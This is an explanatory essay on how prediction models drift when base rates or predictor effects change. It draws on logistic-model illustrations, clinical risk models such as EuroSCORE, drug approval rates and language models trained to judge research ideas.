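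The usual solution is a logistic model, which applies the straight line to the logarithm of the odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. With one predictor x, the model is:

log odds of success = a + b × x

Lowering the intercept a by 0.69 halves every project's odds of success, because adding a fixed number to the log odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. So a changes when the base payoff rate changes but the predictors stay as informative as before, while the slope b changes when a feature becomes more or less strongly associated with success.

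### An illustration with one feature

The numbers in this example are invented. Half of all projects have a promising feature, such as a good pilot result, and 30% of those succeed. Only 10% of the others succeed, so the base payoff rate is 20%. A judge trained on a very large number of these projects would have an intercept of −2.20 and a slope of 1.35, which give predictions of 30% and 10%. The table shows what happens if the judge keeps making those two predictions after conditions change.

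| What changes | Success with the feature | Success without it | Average prediction | Added squared error | Total mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 10% | Correct | 0 | 0.150 |
| All odds halve | 17.6% | 5.3% | 8.5 points too high | 0.009 | 0.106 |
| The feature stops mattering | 20% | 20% | Correct | 0.010 | 0.170 |
| The feature reverses | 10% | 30% | Correct | 0.040 | 0.190 |
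| All odds quadruple | 63.2% | 30.8% | 27 points too low | 0.077 | 0.299 |

The added squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted and true chances. When all odds halve, the gaps are 12.4 and 4.7 percentage points. Their squares, 0.0153 and 0.0022, average about 0.009.

As with continuous outcomes, which kind of change does more damage depends on the size of each. Halving the odds does slightly less damage than making the feature useless, while quadrupling the odds does almost twice as much as reversing the feature.

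Perron and Yamamoto's warning that a smaller error variance can hide a mean shift is especially relevant here. The last column includes the unavoidable error of predicting a yes/no event with a probability, which shrinks as success becomes rarer. When all odds halve, the total falls from 0.150 to 0.106, so the judge would appear to have improved on a test of squared error. But it now predicts 20 successes per 100 projects when only about 11 or 12 occur. Finding a location shift in yes/no outcomes requires comparing the average prediction with the success rate directly.

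With a logistic curve, centring the feature also no longer fully separates the intercept from the slope. If we centre it and let only its slope fall to zero, both groups succeed 17.9% of the time, so the base payoff rate falls by about 2 points.

### Calibration and discrimination

Doctors use similar models to predict disease. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes standard measures of calibration (whether the probabilities match observed frequencies) and discrimination (whether the ranking is right).

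The simplest calibration check fits a second logistic model to the new outcomes, using the log odds that the first model predicted:

log odds of success = A + B × predicted log odds

B is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are spread too widely, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. The calibration intercept is the value of A when B is fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high overall.

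In the illustration, halving all odds gives a calibration intercept of −0.69 and leaves the calibration slope at 1. If the feature stops mattering, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 0. If the feature reverses, the intercept is still 0 and the slope is −1.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. The judge's AUC starts at 0.66 and barely changes when all the odds of success halve or quadruple. It falls to 0.50 when the feature no longer predicts success, and to 0.34 when the feature's relationship to success reverses.

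A model can rank cases very well and still predict too high or too low overall. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91 and its calibration slope was 0.93, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. They point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but make even women at extremely high risk appear safe.

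A calibration slope below 1 doesn't prove that any predictor has changed, because overfitting also pushes the slope below 1 (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). The slope also summarises all the predictors at once, so if one feature becomes more important and another less so, it may stay close to 1 while the ranking gets worse.

We also can't tell from the raw success rate which way the intercept has moved. In one of their examples, a model of coronary artery disease was developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease and tested on patients in Innsbruck, of whom 44% did. The model predicted too much disease in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, even though the disease was more common there. The kinds of cases can change along with the rate, and the same could happen if a research field attracted a different mix of projects.

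### Label shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers have other terms for these changes. Label shift is a change in the share of successes while successes and failures each keep the same mix of features. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) lists "target shift" and "global drift" among its other names. Concept shift is a change in the relation between features and outcomes.

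Under label shift, a simple formula corrects the predictions without retraining the model:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) uses Bayes' theorem to derive the correction for a changed base rate. If the base rate of payoff falls from 20% to 11.1%, the corresponding odds halve from 0.25 to 0.125. Halving each project's odds then lowers a prediction of 30% to 17.6% and one of 10% to 5.3%.

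Label shift resembles a location shift, and concept shift resembles a changed slope, but the match isn't exact. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines label shift only for problems in which the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. When the features cause the outcome, any change in the chance of success for given features counts as concept shift if the mix of features stays the same. By that definition, halving all odds in the illustration would be a concept shift, even though only the intercept moves.

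Research fits partly into both groups. A good pilot result may be a symptom of an idea that was going to work anyway, while a larger budget may help make the idea work. The difference matters because under label shift the mix of features changes too. When the base payoff rate falls to 11.1%, the share of projects with the promising feature should fall from 50% to about 47%.

Saerens and colleagues use this change in the mix to estimate a new base rate before any new outcomes are known, which would be useful for research projects that take years. Their method starts with the old base rate, corrects all the predictions, takes their average as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it on artificial data, with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 20%, the method estimated 21.4% on average, and when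 it was 10%, the estimate was 14.7%. In the 10% case, correcting the predictions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true rate.

The method can give very wrong estimates for other kinds of shift. Suppose a field gets harder and every project's odds of success halve, but researchers keep proposing the same mix of projects. The judge's predictions still average 20%, so the method detects no change. Or suppose success rates stay at 30% with a good pilot and 10% without one, but pilots become fashionable and the share of projects with a good one rises to 60%. The true base payoff rate is then 22%, but the method estimates 52%, because under label shift only a large increase in successes could explain so many good pilots.

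### Ranking, thresholds and budgets

The harm from a shift also depends on what the judge is used for. Suppose a funder has 100 candidate projects, half of which have the promising feature. Each project costs 1 unit and returns 5 if it succeeds, so it breaks even at a 20% chance of success.

One funder has money for 50 projects and funds those with the highest predicted chance of success. Another funds any project with a predicted chance of success above 20%. Both use the old judge's predictions and so choose the 50 projects with the feature. The table compares their results with those of someone who knows the new success rates.

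| What changes | Successes lost when choosing 50 projects | Units lost when funding everything above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| All odds halve | 0 | 5.9 |
| The feature stops mattering | 0 | 0 |
| The feature reverses | 10 | 50 |
| All odds quadruple | 0 | 26.9 |

If every project's odds are multiplied by the same factor, their ranking stays the same, so the funder with a fixed number of grants loses nothing by using the old predictions. The funder with a threshold does lose, whether the odds fall or rise. When all odds halve, the chosen projects succeed only 17.6% of the time and no longer cover their costs. When all odds quadruple, the funder turns down 50 projects that would succeed 30.8% of the time.

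Reversing the feature hurts both funders badly. A useless feature loses them no money in this example, but only because they have no other feature to use and a 20% success rate happens to break even. If a second feature still predicted success, the judge would sometimes choose projects with the useless feature over better ones.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a medical parallel at the same 20% threshold, in which two models of heart disease risk were tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk and would have selected 206.

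Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated how such errors affect decisions. They used net benefit, which is true positives minus false positives weighted by the odds at the threshold. At a 20% threshold, each false positive subtracts a quarter of what a true positive adds, as in the funding example. Models that overestimated risk could do worse than treating nobody when the threshold was above the event rate, and models that underestimated it could do worse than treating everybody when the threshold was below. Likewise, when all odds halve, the threshold funder loses 5.9 and would have done better to fund nothing. In the simulations, calibration errors did less harm when the model discriminated well or the threshold was close to the event rate.

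To decide how much to spend, a funder also needs an accurate estimate of the overall success rate. A funder who wants ten successes and expects 30% of projects to succeed will pay for about 33. If only 17.6% succeed, those 33 will produce about six successes, and reaching ten would take about 57 projects.

Even a pure ranking can change under a common shift in the odds when projects differ in value. Suppose a success without the feature is worth 3.2 times as much as a success with it. At the old rates, the expected values are 0.32 without the feature and 0.30 with it, so the project without it ranks first. After all odds halve, they are 0.168 and 0.176, and the order reverses. Halving the odds reduces a small probability by almost half but a larger one by a smaller proportion, so the ranking by probability stays the same but the ranking by expected value may change.

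### A shift in one research direction

Research fields don't all get harder at the same time. Suppose the candidate projects are split equally between two directions, and that within each direction the feature is as common and as useful as before. If the odds of success halve for every project in the first direction but stay the same in the second, the judge still ranks projects correctly within each direction. But it rates promising projects in both directions as equally good, although those in the first now succeed 17.6% of the time and those in the second 30%.

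With 25 grants to give and 25 promising projects in each direction, the judge can't tell which 25 of the 50 to fund. Choosing at random would produce about 6.0 successes on average, compared with 7.5 if the funder took all 25 from the second direction. The average prediction across all 100 projects is also about 4 points too high, so this one change makes both the level of the predictions and the ranking across directions less accurate.

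A larger shift can make the judge rank projects in the wrong order. If the odds of success in the first direction fall to a fifth of their old value, its promising projects succeed 7.9% of the time. The judge still ranks them above the unpromising projects in the second direction, which succeed 10% of the time.

As with the northern and southern towns, one could call this a changed slope or a location shift, and checking calibration separately for each research direction reveals it either way. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, where they split predictions of death in hospital by patients' race. The model had a higher AUC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but it was badly calibrated for the first group and well calibrated for the second. They warn that their sample was too small to generalise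 from. A funder who split a few hundred finished projects among many research directions would also have too few in each to generalise from.

### Low success rates have little room to fall

Economic intuition can mislead here because a probability can't fall below zero. In the illustration, the worst possible decline is for every project to fail. That would add 0.050 to the squared error, only slightly more than the 0.040 from reversing the feature. In general, total failure adds more than a reversal only if the base payoff rate is more than about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the predictions.

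The limit is tighter when successes are rarer. Suppose a judge predicts 3% for half of all projects and 1% for the others. A fall in the actual success rates to zero would add 0.0005. A tenfold rise, to 30% and 10%, would add about 0.04, some 80 times as much.

Squared error may understate the harm from a decline, though. If the success rate falls from 2% to 1%, squared error hardly changes, but the cost of each success doubles. Flores and colleagues measure differences in disease rates on a log-odds scale because the rates can differ between populations by a factor of ten or more. A funder looking for rare breakthroughs would probably do better with that scale too.

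Average citations and performance gains can shift further than the rate of a rare success. Suppose a judge predicts that a new method will raise a test score by 6 points if it has some feature and by 4 points if it doesn't. If the feature's effect reverses, every prediction is off by 2 points, which adds 4 to the mean squared error. If all gains instead shrink by 4 points, the shift adds 16. It could add more, because a new method can also lower the score. Citation counts can't be negative, but they have no fixed upper limit, so a growing field can push the average far above its old level. Clements and Hendry's emphasis on location shifts therefore seems more likely to apply to judges of these outcomes than to judges of rare successes.

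### Outcomes exist only for projects that someone pursued

An economic forecaster eventually learns what inflation was, whatever the forecast, but a funder never learns whether a rejected project would have succeeded. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines selective labels as the problem that arises when an earlier decision determines whether an outcome is observed. Testing a model only on the observed cases can then give a biased estimate of its performance.

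A funder that sees outcomes only for the projects it funds can mistake a change in what predicts success for a fall in the overall success rate. Suppose it funds only projects with a promising feature, and that feature stops predicting success. The success rate of funded projects falls from 30% to 20%. If the funder assumes that the odds of success have fallen by the same factor for all projects, it will lower its prediction for unfunded projects from 10% to 6.1%, when in fact 20% of them would now succeed. Funding a few low-rated projects at random would reveal the mistake, but slowly.

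Retraining on the funded projects doesn't solve the problem either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a constructed example in which every case the model accepts turns out positive. Retraining on those cases alone pushes the model's coefficient to the largest value allowed, because the training data contain no negative cases. The paper's framework also covers models whose decisions change later outcomes. This could happen in research if scientists learned which features the judge rewards and added them to their proposals.

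Missing failures are easier to correct for if they are missing at a known rate. If a database records every success but only half of all failures, whatever their features, all odds of payoff look twice as high as they are, and a 20% base payoff rate looks like 33%. The label-shift formula can undo this exactly. It can't if researchers are more likely to report failures of some kinds of project than of others, because the slopes will then be wrong as well.

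Even with complete records, detecting a shift takes many finished projects. In the illustration, after all odds halve, the average error typically reaches two standard errors after about 80 outcomes. If instead the feature stops mattering, the gap between the two groups' success rates differs from the predicted 20 points by two standard errors after about 60 outcomes, provided the funder supports both kinds of project equally.

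## In medicine and drug development, do base rates or predictors drift more?

Hospitals record which patients fall ill or die, so researchers can check a prediction model year after year. In two large sets of records, the predicted risks became too high while the models ranked patients about as well as before. This suggests base rates drifted more than predictors did, although a model can keep ranking patients well after some of its predictors have changed.

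### Kidney injury and heart surgery

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven regression and machine-learning models to predict the sudden loss of kidney function that some patients develop in hospital. They fitted the models to admissions from 2003 at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years.

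*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over that period. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, but all the models overpredicted kidney injury. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the machine-learning models.

Davis and colleagues found that changes in the rate of kidney injury were strongly linked to the growing overprediction. The predictors' associations with kidney injury also changed, at the same time as the models diverged from one another. The falling base rate therefore seems to explain the error the models shared.

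The results for deaths within 30 days of admission were similar. In her thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) reports that all the methods kept their ability to rank patients by risk and that overprediction again accompanied falling event rates. Some of the drift in the mortality models came from changes in the kinds of patients admitted, and some methods were less susceptible to this drift than others. A slightly wrong slope could cause such drift once the mean of its predictor moves.

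EuroSCORE, a European model that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of the model on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Start of the record (2001) | End of the record (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Overprediction | 1.5 points | 4.8 points |

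The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. By the end, a hospital with 1,000 typical patients would have expected 76 deaths but had 28.

The overprediction grew by 3.3 points, but the death rate fell by only 1.3. The other 2 points came from higher predictions, because surgeons were operating on older patients and on more people who had recently had a heart attack. Comparing death rates alone would have missed most of the drift. Judging roughly from the averages, the odds of dying for a patient with a given predicted risk halved over the decade.

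*Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that, in a 15-year national series, the death rate among patients in their eighties halved to 4.4%, while their average EuroSCORE stayed high. Halving every patient's odds would change the intercept, but the record doesn't show that the odds fell equally for all patients. The paper attributes the fall partly to better anaesthesia and care, which might have helped patients of all ages. It also suggests that patients may have become fitter for their age, which would reduce the slope on age. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites EuroSCORE as evidence that a model's coefficients need to change over time.

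EuroSCORE II replaced the old model in 2011, with reassessed predictors and new weights. In one hospital, it corrected the level of the predictions without clearly improving the ranking of patients. *Clinical performances of the EuroSCORE II* found that the old logistic version predicted 6.60% mortality and the new model 3.51%, while the actual rate was 3.65%. Ranking did not differ significantly, with AUCs above 0.80 for every version. If the old weights had become badly wrong, the new model should have ranked patients better.

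A Dutch hospital got a different result. In 2,296 patients, *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* found an AUC of 0.871 for the new model and 0.761 for the old logistic version. But a simpler version of the old model, which adds up points for each risk factor, reached 0.840. The gap between the two old versions was larger than the gap between the simpler one and EuroSCORE II, so changed predictors can't fully explain the logistic version's lower AUC. The comparison is also based on only 55 deaths.

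### What a stable AUC can hide

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to differences between places and changes over time. The cases they cite support this, but that doesn't mean slopes are stable.

If every slope shrinks by the same factor, the patients stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. This may be roughly what happened to the thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*. When researchers tested it at another centre, its AUC was still close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.304, so its predictions were spread far too widely.

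The AUC also falls only slightly when one predictor among many stops working. Suppose a model has ten independent, equally useful and normally distributed predictors, and an AUC of 0.80. If one predictor becomes useless and the model keeps using it, the AUC falls to about 0.78. EuroSCORE's AUC varied by more than that within its record. If five of the ten became useless, the AUC would fall to about 0.66, which researchers would notice. The steady AUCs therefore rule out a general collapse of the predictors, but a few predictors could still have changed a lot.

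The AUC can also fall when no slope has changed, because it is harder to rank patients who are more alike. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 models of cardiovascular disease in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of that fall occurred because the new patients were more similar to one another.

### Is it enough to update the intercept?

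Researchers can also find out what has drifted by updating an old model in several ways and comparing the results. If only the base rate has moved, re-estimating the intercept alone should work as well as re-estimating the whole model.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) tried this with a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The researchers fitted the model to 2,853 US patients from 2007–2009, of whom 17.8% died, and tested it on 10,948 patients from 2010–2015, of whom 13.2% died. They updated it every quarter, using data from either the latest quarter or the latest eight quarters. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

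| What they re-estimated | Brier score, one quarter of data | Brier score, eight quarters | AUC, one quarter | AUC, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.608 |
| Intercept and calibration slope | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.607 |
| All 15 coefficients | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.570 | 0.602 |

Re-estimating the intercept worked as well as anything else. With one quarter of data, refitting the whole model cancelled the benefit of updating, because a typical quarter had only about 60 deaths from which to estimate 15 coefficients. But 60 deaths are enough to estimate the overall log odds to within about 0.14, which is well below the change of about 0.35 produced by the fall from 17.8% to 13.2%.

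The success of the intercept update therefore doesn't prove that the slopes stayed the same. A real change in slopes may not be worth correcting, as Boot and Pick argue about small breaks in economic series. This explanation is less convincing with eight quarters of data, or roughly 3,650 patients, and refitting still gave no advantage.

This model was also weak, so its slopes had little predictive value to lose. Predicting the new average of 13.2% for every patient would have produced a Brier score of about 0.115, better than the old model's 0.118 and only slightly worse than the best updated version's score.

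Schnellinger and colleagues also used a formal test to choose the update each quarter. With one quarter of data, the test selected no change 12 times, a new intercept 3 times, a new intercept and calibration slope 4 times, and a full refit 5 times. It never selected a full refit with two quarters of data, but did so 5 times with four quarters. Because the selections varied with the amount of data, they are weak evidence for or against changed slopes.

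For a model of COVID-19 survival, too, updating only the intercept worked almost as well as updating both the intercept and the calibration slope. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reports that the updates reduced the average gap between predicted and actual survival rates by about 10 percentage points, and that all the methods had similar AUCs.

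Researchers got a similar result when they applied a model of complications after lung surgery to patients in China. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* shows that re-estimating the intercept cut every patient's predicted odds by almost half and was enough for adequate calibration. A full refit changed some slopes drastically, with open-chest surgery going from raising the predicted risk to lowering it, but the AUC rose only from 0.694 to 0.703, well within the margin of error.

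A model of the chance of having a baby through IVF had the opposite problem. In *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth*, re-estimating the intercept alone barely changed it, from −0.995 to −0.983, so the average prediction was about right. Re-estimating the calibration slope reduced every predictor's effect by about a quarter. In a full refit, the effect of injecting sperm directly into the egg fell from 0.216 to almost zero. The old slopes were evidently too large for the new data, though overfitting in the original model could explain part of the excess.

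The intercept accounted for most of the forecast failure in three of these four examples. Four examples are too few to establish how often this happens, and the lung-surgery model was applied to a new population, so its failure may reflect a difference between places instead of drift.

Updating can also make a model worse when nothing has changed. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated changes in the event rate. A model left alone kept a calibration slope within 0.02 of the ideal, but its calibration intercept moved steadily away from zero. When the event rate stayed constant, the updated models were less well calibrated than the one left alone. Hendry similarly found that differencing a money-demand model that was already correct made it worse.

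### Drug approval rates

Drug development is closer to research funding, because each programme is a bet that a drug will work for a particular disease. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials test it on many more patients before regulators decide whether to approve it.

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* uses three-year windows of data to estimate the chance that a programme entering Phase 1 will end in approval. The chance fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013. It then rose, although the 2015 figure is too high because some failing programmes had not yet been counted as failures.

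Most of the change in the overall success rate came from the transitions from Phase 1 to Phase 2 and from Phase 2 to Phase 3. Success rates in different disease areas mostly rose and fell together, which suggests a common cause. A growing share of cancer drugs, which rarely succeed, could have lowered the overall rate by itself, but not the rates in other disease areas.

Other data show a similar recovery. *The endless frontier?* covers projects started in the United States, Europe or Japan since 1990. Failure rates were lower for phases started in 2010–2013 than for those started in 2000–2009, and the drop was statistically significant in every phase except Phase 3. But failure rates in clinical trials were still higher than in the 1990s.

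Differences in how success is counted can look like drift in the base rate. For 2000–2015, *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* gives an overall success rate of 13.8% when it traces each programme from start to finish, but 6.9% when it counts each phase separately. An industry analysis of 2006–2015, described in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, gives 9.6%. A funder who trained a judge on one of these figures and checked it against another could see a large shift even if the true rate had not changed.

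The fall from 11.2% to 5.2% does not have this problem because the same method produced both figures. To get ten approvals, a company would have needed about 89 programmes at the 2005 rate and 192 at the 2013 rate.

These success rates don't show whether a model that predicts approval would have kept its ranking ability, but they allow a rough comparison for a model that uses only the disease area. When each phase is counted separately, success rates for 2005–2015 ranged from 2.1% for cancer to 13.5% for eye diseases. Their standard deviation, weighted by the number of Phase 1 programmes, was about 3.3 percentage points.

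If disease area, this simple model's only predictor, had stopped mattering while the overall rate stayed the same, the model's mean squared error would have risen by 0.033², or about 0.0011. The 6-point fall in the overall rate would have added about 0.0036, more than three times as much. The two increases would be equal for a better model whose predictions had a standard deviation of 6 points.

### Why the WhyShift benchmark seems to disagree

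*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a machine-learning paper, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its benchmark, WhyShift, divides a model's loss of accuracy between X-shifts, which are changes in the mix of cases, and Y|X-shifts, or concept shifts, which are changes in the outcome for cases with the same predictors. Y|X-shifts were the most common in the five datasets studied, which covered incomes, house moves, health insurance, taxi rides and road accidents.

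But Y|X-shifts include changes in the intercept, such as a halving of every project's odds of success. EuroSCORE's overprediction is also a Y|X-shift, since patients with the same predicted risk became less likely to die. The benchmark therefore doesn't compare base rates with slopes, and its main result is consistent with either one drifting more.

Five of the six natural shifts that Liu and colleagues selected for detailed tests are between places, such as training a model on New York City taxi rides and testing it on Bogotá's. The only shift over time concerns public health insurance in New York in 2010 and 2017, where the change in the mix of people mattered more than the change in outcomes. They chose the six to represent different patterns, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each kind is.

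Their most detailed example is a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. They trained it in California, and it performed much worse in Puerto Rico. The relation between predictors and income differed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. This unevenness is consistent with a change in some slopes.

Adding a measure of English proficiency removed much of the loss. The original model had left out a variable whose average differs between California and Puerto Rico, which is how an omitted variable causes forecast failure in Clements and Hendry's theory. Adding it didn't noticeably help a California model in South Dakota.

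Later work still focuses on shifts between places. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) tests 7,650 geographical shifts in three of the same kinds of census data. Its method is also meant to supply information about missing variables whose distributions differ between places. TabReD, a benchmark from Yandex Research, would suit the question about drift better because it splits all eight of its datasets by time. Researchers could calculate the calibration intercept and slope for each later period and see which one moves further from its ideal value.

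### From patients to research projects

The medical and drug records make it plausible that the base payoff rate could drift a lot while a learned research judge still ranked projects fairly well. They are less useful for predicting which way the rate would drift. Death rates in the hospital records mostly fell as care improved, whereas drug success rates fell for years and then recovered. A funder who extrapolated the 2005–2013 decline would have been too pessimistic about the following years.

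Research outcomes also take longer to arrive. Surgeons know within a year whether a transplant patient has survived, but drugs spend a median of about six to seven years in clinical trials outside cancer and 13 years for cancer. Intermediate results can give an earlier warning. Most of the change in drug success rates came from the early phases, so a company could have noticed much of it before the final approval decisions.

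A changed base rate is also easier to notice than a changed predictor. Some trials use biomarkers, such as a gene mutation, to select patients who are likely to respond to a drug. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* reports that programmes that did this had a 10.3% chance of approval, compared with 5.5% for the others. If that advantage disappeared, a funder would need about 500 finished programmes, half of them with biomarkers, to detect the change at two standard errors. It would need only about 55 to detect a fall in the overall rate from 11.2% to 5.2%.

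Predictors of research success may also be less stable than a patient's age or kidney function, because their definitions are less settled. The biomarker advantage disappeared when the same study also counted trials that were evaluating new biomarkers. A judge could lose a useful predictor if a database started applying the biomarker label more broadly. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes nine real examples in which a change in how doctors measured a predictor made a model's probabilities wrong.

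Decisions based on the predictions can change the outcomes too. If doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully, fewer of those patients die and the model appears to overestimate their risk. Conversely, if a funder gave extra staff and money to the projects a judge rated highly, those projects could succeed more often than the judge predicted, making the features behind those ratings look more valuable than they were.

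## How do models trained to judge research hold up over time?

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to judge research ideas before anyone tests them. Some do well on research published after their training data ends. But in most of the tests, the model picks which of two ideas did better, so the results measure ranking and can't show whether the overall share of ideas that succeed has changed.

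### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from AI conference papers. Each pair comes from a single paper that compared the two methods on at least three benchmarks (standard tests), and the winner is the method that did better on more of them. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from before June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than that.

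After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs, up from about 52% before. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right. Guessing separately each time would score 25%, and sticking to one random guess per pair would score 50%.

This does test the model on future research, but only over a short period. The paper came out in June 2025, so the newest test ideas are at most about a year past the cut-off. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, whose knowledge ends in September 2021, on the same pairs, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that weaker reasoning and outdated knowledge both held it back, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

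Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict from titles and abstracts which of two papers has more citations. They built 720,341 pairs from papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2024, matching the two papers in each pair by field and date. The table compares accuracy on 1,000 pairs like those used for training with accuracy on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

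| Model before training | Accuracy on pairs like the training data | Accuracy on pairs from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 57.9% | 58.7% |

The two Qwen3 models did as well on 2025 papers as on older ones. Four of the five models from the older Qwen2.5 family scored 7 to 8 points lower on the 2025 papers. The largest of these four dropped by about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It lost 12 points in computer science and 14 in mathematics but only 2 in physics, and physics also held up best for the other three.

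If the features that predict citations had simply changed, the Qwen3 models' accuracy should have fallen too, since Tong and colleagues trained them on pairs from the same period. One possible reason it didn't is that these models are newer, so their original training data may have included text about some of the 2025 research. Tong and colleagues find that their training still improves accuracy on papers published after each original model's release, but an improvement over the original model doesn't show that accuracy stayed as high as on older papers.

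The outcome also changes slightly between the two tests. Papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations, so the later test measures how well a model predicts early attention. Some features may predict early attention well and lasting influence badly, or the reverse.

Tong and colleagues also trained versions on computer science papers alone. The Qwen2.5-32B version scored 81.8% across all fields, as good as the version trained on every field. This model lost nothing on unfamiliar fields but almost 8 points on papers from a later year. Qwen3-30B's score instead fell to 76.4% when it was trained only on computer science, but did not fall over time. With results this mixed, it's hard to say whether the predictors of success vary more between fields or between years.

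Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, report an accuracy of 77.1%, almost identical to Wen and colleagues' figure. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language-processing tasks and, for their main test, split the ideas from each period between training and testing. The test ideas are therefore no newer than the training ideas, so this test doesn't measure how well the model judges future research.

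A second test used 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later and from leaderboards outside language processing. The same model scored 45.7% on it, a fall of 31 points. GPT-5, which hadn't been trained on the older pairs, fell by 15 points, from 61.1% to 46.0%. So perhaps half of the trained model's fall came from the new pairs being harder for any model. The rest could be due to the later date, the different fields or both.

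### Why pairs hide a common shift

In the earlier illustration, projects with a promising feature succeed 30% of the time and others 10% of the time. If a judge compares one project of each kind, and we keep only the pairs in which exactly one project succeeds, the promising project is the successful one in 79% of those pairs.

If all odds of success halve, the success rates fall to 17.6% and 5.3%. The promising project still accounts for 79% of the pairs with one success. In the logistic model, the intercept *a* is the same for both projects and cancels:

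log odds that A is the one that succeeds = b × (x of A − x of B)

A test on such pairs can therefore detect a change in the slope *b* but not in *a*. The same is true of amounts, because if every new method's gain shrinks by 4 points, the difference between any two stays the same.

The shift leaves one trace in the raw data. The share of pairs with exactly one success falls from 34% to 21%, because more pairs now contain two failures. But researchers who build these datasets usually discard pairs without a clear winner. Wen and colleagues remove ties, Tong and colleagues require one paper to have significantly more citations, and Mule and colleagues, in their main dataset, keep only pairs whose scores differ by a minimum amount.

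Matching removes other kinds of shift as well. If papers in one field began to receive twice as many citations, the change wouldn't appear in pairs matched by field and date. Mule and colleagues rescale the results on each leaderboard to run from 0 to 1, which removes any change in the typical size of a gain. There are good reasons to match and rescale. Without matching by date, for instance, a model could score well just by choosing the older paper, which has had longer to collect citations.

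Good accuracy on future pairs is therefore evidence that the predictors of success stayed fairly stable. It is no evidence of whether the base payoff rate halved, doubled or stayed the same. It also provides little evidence about which research direction a funder should choose, since the pairs mostly compare ideas within one paper, leaderboard or field.

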